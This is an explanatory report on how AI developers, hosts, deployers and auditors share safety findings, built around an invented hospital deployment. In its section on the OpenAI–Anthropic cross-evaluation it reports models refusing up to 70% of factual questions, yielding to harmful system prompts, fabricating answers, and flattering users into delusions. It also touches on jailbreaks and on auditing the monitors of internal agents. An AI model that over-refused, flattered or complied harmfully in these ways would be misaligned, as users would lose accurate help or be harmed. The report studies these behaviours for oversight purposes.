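Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements. It gives no count of reports and no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also notes that little about the mechanism is public. The agreement shows that rivals can set up a confidential channel, but outsiders can't yet judge how much it has improved members' safety.

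Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. This rule would discourage free-riding among rivals, but extending it to a supply chain would be a mistake. A hospital group with no security researchers, for example, has little to offer at first, and excluding it would harm its patients.

### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. One criterion is sharing information with peers and governments. A high score requires a firm commitment that specifies what the company will share and with whom. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on this criterion, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%.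 Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. The low scorers tended to write that they "may" share information, or mentioned outsiders only as a source of advice.

The scores measure written promises, which can differ from practice. OpenAI had already signed the Forum's agreement and published its tests of a rival's models, so its 10% score probably reflects a vague document more than an unwillingness to share. Companies can also weaken their promises. xAI's February 2025 framework committed it to notifying law enforcement immediately, but by August the company had changed this to "may notify". Anthropic issued a new version of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing, so its 90% score may not apply to the current text.

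All twelve companies scored zero on a criterion that asks them to let outside evaluators write reports independently and without suppression. A deployer that wants an auditor's unresolved recommendations will therefore have to secure them by contract.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together on 27 August. Each company used the other's API and relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. They showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

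*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise, in which a version of Claude played the user in thousands of long conversations. Claude also scored the replies. Overall, OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, when their system prompt encouraged it. All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In some conversations, a model first advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later.

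OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better at this than o3. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a hard test of factual questions without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

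Neither company treated these results as a ranking. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of Anthropic's test conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions also favoured Claude, because OpenAI's testers had developed the prompts by attacking particular models and then replayed them on Claude, so they could have missed weaknesses that only Claude has. Both companies tested the models without the instructions and filters that surround them in products such as ChatGPT, so a deployer can learn little from the exchange about how its own system will behave.

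The main benefit of the exercise seems to have been better tests. Bowman and colleagues found many ways to improve their evaluations, while OpenAI found that the weaknesses Anthropic reported generally matched its existing priorities. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software for them, whereas Bowman and colleagues said the exercise took substantial logistical effort and expected such exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing. They thought publishing test materials would be easier to scale. Publishing would also help deployers more, since anyone could then run the tests on their own configuration.

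iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude soon afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Researchers at both companies still hoped to repeat the exercise, and in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a formal agreement.

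The proposed contract would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but neither could have kept the other's data. It is unclear whether they ever signed it. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean news report, places the negotiations earlier in the year and says that both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes them as still under way. A binding contract could have protected the testers' access from the next commercial dispute. But it would have covered only models already on sale, so the findings could not have informed decisions about whether to release them. Elon Musk suggested that month that rival companies should check each other's models before release.

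### Obstacles to sharing

Trade secrets are the most common reason to withhold a finding, and often a weak one, because the recipient rarely needs the secret part. The developer can tell the hospital group that accuracy falls after the tenth medicine without revealing how it trained the model. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar division, in which governments would receive details of training and development, and other developers only information about risks, harms and safeguards. They admit that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer may also make it more capable. In such cases the developer can share the result and keep the method secret, or show the method to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

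Privacy is a harder problem because the best evidence of a failure is often a real conversation. Removing the patient's name may not be enough to hide their identity if few people take that combination of medicines. The hospital group can keep the original and write a similar question about an invented patient, then check that it produces the same failure before sending it to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the problem in their exchange by using test prompts and simulated users.

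Some customers also insist on "zero data retention", under which the AI company keeps no copy of their prompts and replies. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that the two companies are fighting over such policies as customers increasingly demand guaranteed control of their data. Under these policies, the developer cannot look up a failed conversation, so the deployer has to keep its own records for long enough to investigate.

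Competition law mainly affects sharing between rivals. Felstead finds possible problems under US rules with agreements that restrict output, fix prices or divide markets, and with exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of legal action can discourage cooperation. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation (training a model on a better model's answers), but they limit what they share because they are unsure what the law allows, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

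The fear has some basis. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to cooperate on the pace of AI development, and the heads of rival companies expressed support. SBS reports that paying subscribers responded with an antitrust lawsuit. But the lawsuit concerns slowing development, which looks far more like restricting output than reporting a jailbreak does. Companies can lower the risk by keeping safety findings separate from discussions about the pace of development. A sharing agreement should list the permitted information and uses, as the Forum's does, and exclude prices and sales plans.

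Governments would have to provide more certainty. Felstead suggests official guidance, or legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. In evidence to Congress, the Forum's director also called for clear guidance on competition and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

A hospital group does not compete with its AI developer, so competition law should rarely stop them from sharing findings. Sharing with a host that trains its own models is more delicate, because the host learns from a change notice when a rival will release an update. The developer can require the host to show the notice only to the staff who run the platform.

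Companies also worry that a candid report will later serve as evidence against them. The parties can agree that a report is not an admission of fault and that they will not use near-miss reports in claims against each other. Their contract does not bind an injured patient or a regulator, so wider protection requires the authorities to act. In US aviation, for example, the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person promptly reports the event to a NASA-run system.

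The Frontier Model Forum wants a rule that sharing a finding with peers does not in itself trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. Its members would benefit from such a rule, and a broad version could let a company keep a serious incident private among peers. A safer rule would protect the act of sharing but keep any existing duty to report the incident.

Finally, some findings would help attackers, so the usual remedy is to write two versions. The organisation that can fix the flaw receives the full steps, and everyone else receives a description, a severity rating and a temporary measure. Bowman and colleagues did something similar when they publicly reported that a model had explained how to prepare a biological weapon, but removed the instructions from their report. The shorter version has to be specific enough to act on. For example, the hospital group could act on "Block uploaded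 documents until Friday" but not on "Some prompts can bypass the safeguards".

### How drug companies exchange reports of side effects

Drug companies have faced a version of this problem for decades. One company may hold the licence for a drug while another sells it, and a patient who feels ill may contact either. The companies therefore sign a contract, often called a safety data exchange agreement. It typically specifies what counts as a report, how quickly each partner must pass reports on, who keeps the main database and who informs each regulator.

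The contract supplements legal duties. US rules allow a drug distributor to send reports of serious side effects to the licence holder instead of the regulator, if it does so within five calendar days. The licence holder has 15 calendar days to report serious, unexpected side effects to the regulator. An AI contract can copy these arrangements, but in most cases no comparable law will require the parties to follow them.

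Under international guidelines, a valid drug report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction before passing the report on. The Forum similarly warns that deadlines for AI reports lead to premature and unreliable reports if they assume a finished analysis of causes. An AI report needs different contents, however, because the hospital's system changes whenever somebody edits the prompt, the model or the filter, while every packet of a drug should contain the same substance. A minimum AI report would therefore include the versions of all three, the question or a reconstruction of it, the reply, and the harm that followed or could have followed.

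Drug companies also reconcile their records. Partners regularly compare lists of the reports they have sent and received to find any that are missing. Suppose the hospital group and the developer do this after their first month. The hospital group has sent 14 reports, but the developer has received only 11. The other three went to the host's support desk, which closed them because the filter was working as designed.

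## Running separate assessments and comparing the results

Assessors who work separately are less likely to overlook the same thing, because they ask different questions and see different parts of the system. Once the hospital group and the developer exchange findings regularly, they may be tempted to rely on a single good assessment, probably the developer's. That would save money, but any mistake in it would spread to every party, and nobody would have another result to check it against.

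Separate assessments lose part of their advantage if the parties read each other's results first. Each party should therefore write down its method, its definition of a harmful answer and its conclusion before opening the others' reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors formally register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they have any results. Urgent warnings are an exception, and the developer should send them at once even if they influence the hospital group's tests.

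### What each party can test

The developer can test the model more deeply than anyone else. It can compare versions saved during training, and it can remove the safeguards to see what the model would do if they failed. The host can test its filter, confirm which version is running and compare the model's draft with the filtered reply.

A company that offers someone else's model can also test it before customers get access. In 2025 Microsoft ran its own safety tests on xAI's Grok 4 before offering the model widely. Microsoft was in effect both host and deployer, since it was adding the model to its own service, and it could hold the model back if the results were bad. Tests at that stage happen before customers have built anything with the model, so they do not replace each customer's own tests.

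The hospital group is responsible for testing the complete path from a patient's question to the reply. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to reach the system as its users would and to copy real operating conditions. Many earlier evaluations were narrower, treating models like chatbots and prompting them as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The hospital's model also reads a calendar and a list of medicines, so the tests need invented patients with realistic records.

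A pharmacist who spends one minute on each reply would need about 33 hours to mark 2,000 replies. France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results would affect a decision, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The hospital group could start with questions about medicines and leave those about parking for later.

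According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), auditors can confirm a developer's claims, use methods the developer did not choose, and supply expertise it lacks. Buck, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes producing facts, such as by attacking a safeguard, from analysing evidence that others have produced. Buck suspects that these two jobs need different skills and that outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts that matter. A deployer who commissions an audit should decide which job it needs done, because a firm that is good at judging a developer's safety case may know nothing about drug interactions.

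The tests closest to real use are also the hardest to interpret. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, as saying that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. The hospital group's result will be the most relevant to patients, but another assessor may therefore struggle to reproduce it.

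An auditor's tests can also lose their value if the developer sees them. Testing a model through the developer's API gives the developer the questions, and a developer that trains on them will get better scores without necessarily having a safer model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the audit institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The pilot used hardware checks and agreed redactions of code to keep each side's secrets from the other. It could not verify everything, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. A cheaper precaution is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep or train on the questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding distinctive marker text to the test material, making it possible to check later whether a model has trained on it.

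### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long the auditor works, what it can see and how much it has to accept without checking.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions; a few internal documents | Runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities; reviews documents; interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
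| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests; checks that the tested model is the one in use; compares policy with practice | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Monitors the company continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
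| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Uses several independent teams; tests hardware for tampering; offers rewards to whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, a million dollars or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

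Auditors also face stricter requirements at higher levels. A single organisation can carry out an AAL-1 audit if it discloses its conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors who do not depend on one client and who wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

The review that the hospital group relied on before launch was probably AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues give a typical conclusion at this level, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Even if such a statement is accurate, a hospital learns nothing from it about medicines. Deployers should therefore check an audit's scope before its level, because a modest test of medical answers could help a hospital more than years of work on the developer's computer security. Even in a cheaper audit, deployers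 should also ask for one feature of AAL-2, the check that the tested model is the one customers receive.

The levels are a proposal, and claims about what each would catch are based mainly on reasoning and on experience in other industries. Nobody has yet shown that an AAL-3 audit of an AI company finds most concealment.

### Embedded assessments

Embedded assessments, audits in which outsiders get employee-like access, usually take place in the developer's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the first was at Anthropic in March 2026. One person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

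The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the breach of another AI company, Hugging Face. The team had planned two days on site and needed six. It could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. It also had so much material to review that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

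Both pilots gave the evaluators unusually deep access to a narrow area, and neither lasted longer than a short AAL-1 audit. They show that developers can admit outsiders and that outsiders can find things quickly. But with so few people and days, finding nothing in any other area would have meant little.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose lead author worked at the research institute GovAI, sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle in advance.

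| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work; the developer explains any refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous; flexible reviews until that is feasible |
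| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What are the terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
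| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later, a government body if the others fail |

The recommendation for continuous access is the most demanding. Findings from a fixed visit soon become outdated, whereas a resident team can follow changes and check whether a repair worked. But evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may become reluctant to criticise them. The paper suggests rotating staff or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Rotation helps, but each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and few people are qualified to do the work.

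The paper concentrates on developers' internal use of AI rather than on deployments such as a hospital website. Deployers can still benefit, because an embedded evaluator could check whether the developer really reruns the tests listed in its change notices. Customers cannot check this themselves. Deployers who want this check should ask for it before the developer and the evaluator agree on the scope.

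The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for embedded work. Evaluators should have full editorial control over their reports and should disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They should have no other significant business with the developer, and their pay or other rewards should not depend on what they find.

The next round of assessments only partly meets these conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI applies after training. Goodfire's role seems closer to technical help than to an audit, because it will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's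 researchers, although it will also publish findings.

Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, many times the effort of either pilot. But the commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The evaluators will instead get "some of the same internal resources" that researchers use, depending on the task. The criticism is fair, though selected access may be enough for a narrow question. Limited access is a greater problem when evaluators need to look for something nobody has thought to ask about.

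### Who pays and who can redact

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, working through its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. This appears to conflict with the Forum's condition on other business. A critical report could endanger a partnership that is probably worth more to Accenture than the audit, though Accenture may still do honest work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

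A rule that an auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result is necessary, but Brundage and colleagues consider it too weak on its own, because the auditor may still want another contract. In other industries, a client becomes a concern when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. That limit may be unrealistic for frontier AI, which has few possible clients.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund would make it harder for any one developer to punish an auditor. The members could still reduce the total, so someone outside the industry should choose the auditors and set the budget. Auditors can also protect themselves by having other work. Buck says that Redwood depends little on official relationships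 with developers, so losing them would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten its survival.

Control over publication has caused an open dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

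Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve the full text, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

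Both positions leave room for disagreement, because the evidence for a risk is often confidential too. Amodei would let a company remove commercially sensitive material but not a merely unfavourable finding, yet a weakness in a product could easily be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with this better than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. The earlier terms for the Hugging Face investigation were looser and let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

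Before relying on a report, deployers should check whether the auditor explains how any redactions affect its conclusions. If the auditor writes that a redaction does not affect them, a deployer such as a hospital group can reasonably rely on the report. If the auditor writes that it does, or doesn't address the question, the deployer should ask to read the redacted part under a confidentiality agreement.

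### Whether staff can speak freely

Documents rarely record everything an auditor needs, so audits depend on employees answering questions candidly. Apollo's agreement allows it to publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, raised the question of what employees risk by talking. OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, the week after they took place. Two of the researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

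Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Scripps News reports in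 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The statement refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but OpenAI gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that it agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models.

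The public evidence is not enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the agreement it signed with METR in November counts against that. The dismissals could seriously affect other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but an employee who cannot tell which conversation led to a dismissal has good reason to avoid all of them.

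Clear rules would help both sides. Before an audit starts, the developer should tell its staff in writing who may speak to the auditor, which material they may share and whom to ask when unsure. If someone shares too much in good faith, the first response should be to recover the material. The agreement should also preserve employees' and evaluators' legal rights to report wrongdoing. The hospital group needs similar rules for its own nurses, who may hesitate to tell an auditor that they skip checks on busy days.

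### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent finding protects people only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers identified 211 that concerned a particular model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

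The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a developer that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded. Developers do sometimes act fast, as when Anthropic repaired one problem less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But a customer cannot tell a silent repair from an ignored finding. When an auditor reports a serious flaw, the hospital group should ask the developer what it changed and ask the auditor to repeat the test. Until it has the developer's answer and the new test result,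 it should assume the flaw is still there.

### Comparing three results

Suppose the hospital group wants to let the model resume answering questions about medicines. The developer, the hospital group and the auditor each run 2,000 trials on the same model version, using their own questions about patients taking up to ten medicines and asking each question once. These figures are invented.

| | Developer | Hospital group | Auditor |
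|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | The model alone | The model, the hospital's prompt and the host's filter | The model and the hospital's prompt |
| What counts as harmful | Advice to take a dangerous dose or combination | The same, or a reply without a warning the patient needs | As for the hospital group |
| Harmful answers | 2 (0.1%) | 24 (1.2%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| Likely range of the true rate (95% interval) | 0.01% to 0.4% | 0.8% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 1.0% |

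The hospital group's rate is twelve times the developer's, but they did not test the same thing. Only the hospital group included the filter, and the developer also left out the prompt. Assessors should check for such differences before arguing about who tested better. In other cases, the difference could lie in the tools, the settings or the purpose of the test. UK AISI distinguishes tests of a model's best possible performance from tests of its performance in expected use, and two good assessors could get different numbers because they chose different kinds of test.

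The parties also define harmful answers differently. The developer did not count missing warnings, which were the reason the hospital group suspended these replies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state exactly what they measured, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose. If the parties have done this and kept the model's answers, they can correct a mismatch without new trials. Here, the hospital's pharmacists mark the developer's 2,000 answers again using the wider definition, and the number of harmful answers rises from 2 to 9.

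Next comes sampling error, the variation that chance alone would produce. When harmful answers are rare and two assessors run the same number of trials, the standard error of the difference between their counts is roughly the square root of the sum of the counts. For the hospital group and the auditor:

√(24 + 12) = 6, and (24 − 12) / 6 = 2

The results are therefore about two standard errors apart. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This is a good reason to look for a cause, but only weak evidence that one exists. The developer's original 2 and the hospital group's 24 are more than four standard errors apart, so chance is a very poor explanation for that gap.

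The calculation assumes that each trial adds new information. If each party had asked 200 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always answered a repeated question the same way, they would have learned little more from 2,000 trials than from 200. The standard error would be about three times as large, and the gap between 24 and 12 would be only weak evidence of a real difference. Assessors should therefore report how many different questions they asked as well as the number of trials.

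A statistical test can suggest that two results differ, but assessors have to read the answers to find out why. The host supplies the model's drafts for the hospital group's 24 harmful replies. In 13 of them, the draft contained the right warning and the filter deleted it. The other 11 are well within sampling error of the auditor's 12 and the developer's corrected 9. The filter is the most likely reason for the gap, and the developer's unusually low figure came mainly from its definition.

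### Why the worst result should stand

The three original results total 38 harmful answers in 6,000 trials, or 0.63%, but that average doesn't describe the system patients use, which has the prompt and the filter and failed 1.2% of the time. An average also gives the most weight to whoever runs the most trials. If the developer ran 20,000 trials and its failure rate stayed the same, the combined figure would fall to 0.23%, even though patients would be using the same system. Pooling makes sense only when the assessors tested the same system with the same definition of a harmful answer and comparable questions. It then gives a more precise estimate.

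The hospital group should act on the worst result until someone explains it. Anyone who wants to rely on a lower figure needs to support their explanation with evidence that others can check, such as the drafts from the host or a repeated test with one component changed.

If the pharmacists had mistakenly marked safe replies as harmful, the hospital group would correct its figure. But if the filter caused the result, 1.2% remains the right figure for the system in use until somebody changes the filter and tests again. People can easily confuse explaining a bad result with fixing it, especially when the cause lies with another company.

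This rule can exaggerate risk, because the highest of several uncertain results tends to be too high, and more so as the number of assessors grows. If ten assessors tested identical systems that produce 12 harmful answers per 2,000 trials on average, the highest count would typically be about 17. One assessor's careless test could also alarm everyone. The rule should therefore apply only to results that come with a stated method and the system's answers, and it should be used to decide on temporary precautions rather than to make the final estimate of risk. Having nurses read replies about medicines for another two weeks does much less harm than one serious overdose. Where a precaution would itself harm people, for example by closing a service that patients rely on, the parties need to weigh that harm against the risk.

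Missing evidence raises a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, since otherwise a company with bad results does better by hiding them. Buck sees the value of this but warns that scores based on such conclusions lose credibility with people who know more. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little, and this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. An assessor can avoid some of this loss of credibility by reporting its best estimate separately from the assumption it will act on. If the host had refused to supply the drafts, the hospital group could write that the filter probably caused half the failures, but that it will treat all 24 as unexplained until the host provides the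 drafts.

In this case the host cooperates and adds the deletion signal, so filtered replies go to a nurse. The hospital group runs another 2,000 trials and finds 10 harmful replies that no nurse would have seen. In all 10, the model's draft already lacked the warning, so the next fix has to be made by the developer or in the hospital group's own prompt.

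## Deciding when to reassess and holding a joint review

Suppose the developer and the hospital group fix most of the remaining missing warnings. Another 2,000 trials produce 5 harmful replies, and the hospital group lets the model answer questions about medicines again. The new figure applies to one model version with one prompt, one filter and two data sources (the calendar and the list of medicines). Any of these can change, so the parties should agree on triggers, which are the events, measurements and dates that start a reassessment. They also need to know which findings a change affects, because repeating every test each time is impractical.

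### Dates, events and continuous measurement

A fixed date is the simplest trigger. It catches slow changes that nobody would report as an event, such as nurses gradually spending less time on each message. But a problem that appears just after one review may last until the next. If nothing has changed, the parties repeat work for little benefit. A deadline can also make the work worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company used to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late. The extra days had allowed better tests, so the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That probably improved the tests, but it doubled the time a problem could last if nothing else prompted a review.

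Reassessment after an event starts when somebody makes or notices a change. If the change is planned, the parties can finish testing before it reaches any patient. This method takes little work for a stable product and a lot for one that changes every week. It misses changes that nobody reports or whose importance nobody recognises.

Continuous measurement relies on automatic checks and regular samples. For example, the hospital group could send the same 50 questions through the complete path every night and compare the replies with earlier ones. This can reveal a change that nobody announced, such as a new filter rule. It takes few resources to run once built, but it detects only what it measures, and a person has to investigate each alarm.

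Brundage and colleagues recommend choosing a method of reassessment based on how quickly the thing being assessed changes. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture every six or twelve months, holding reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and continuously monitoring a model's configuration and behaviour. A deployer can divide its own work similarly by reviewing staffing and contracts yearly, running tests after every change to the prompt or tools, and asking the nightly questions.

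Anthropic reassesses risk both on a schedule and after certain events. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A weakened safeguard does not require a separate analysis. Anthropic generally reports such changes in the next Risk Report, so a customer who relied on these reports alone might learn of one almost six months late.

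### Triggers and the people who watch them

Each trigger needs someone who is in a position to notice it. In the hospital case, the parties could agree on these:

| Trigger | Who can notice it | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developer, then host | The release plan; the version number attached to each reply |
| New tools or permissions | Hospital group | A difference between the live settings and the approved ones |
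| New user group | Hospital group | Parents asking about children's doses; messages in a new language |
| Weakened safeguard | Host, developer or hospital group, depending on the safeguard | A changed filter rule; a new jailbreak; nurses taking longer to answer |
| Incident | Hospital group | A complaint, or a patient admitted after following a reply |
| Near miss | Nurses and pharmacists | A dangerous reply that they corrected in time |
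| Similar model's failure | Developer and auditor | Reports from other companies, which a hospital rarely sees |
| Better test or new method of attack | Auditor | Published research; results from other clients |

A trigger should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it has occurred. People could argue over "nurses respond too slowly", so a better trigger is "nurses answer more than 5% of flagged messages late in any week". The Frontier Model Forum describes an "if-then" structure in developers' capability thresholds, where developers decide the response in advance. This helps because nobody then has to propose a delay just before a launch.

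The hardest question is how large a change must be to require reassessment. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. A practical rule for a supply chain is to reassess whenever a change makes a recorded validity condition false, so that the parties don't have to argue about whether the change is "major". The rule misses changes to conditions that nobody recorded, which is one reason to keep some reviews on fixed dates.

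### The reassessment cycle in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a full reassessment cycle for developers. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote this voluntary code to help developers comply with the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risks" and applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter.

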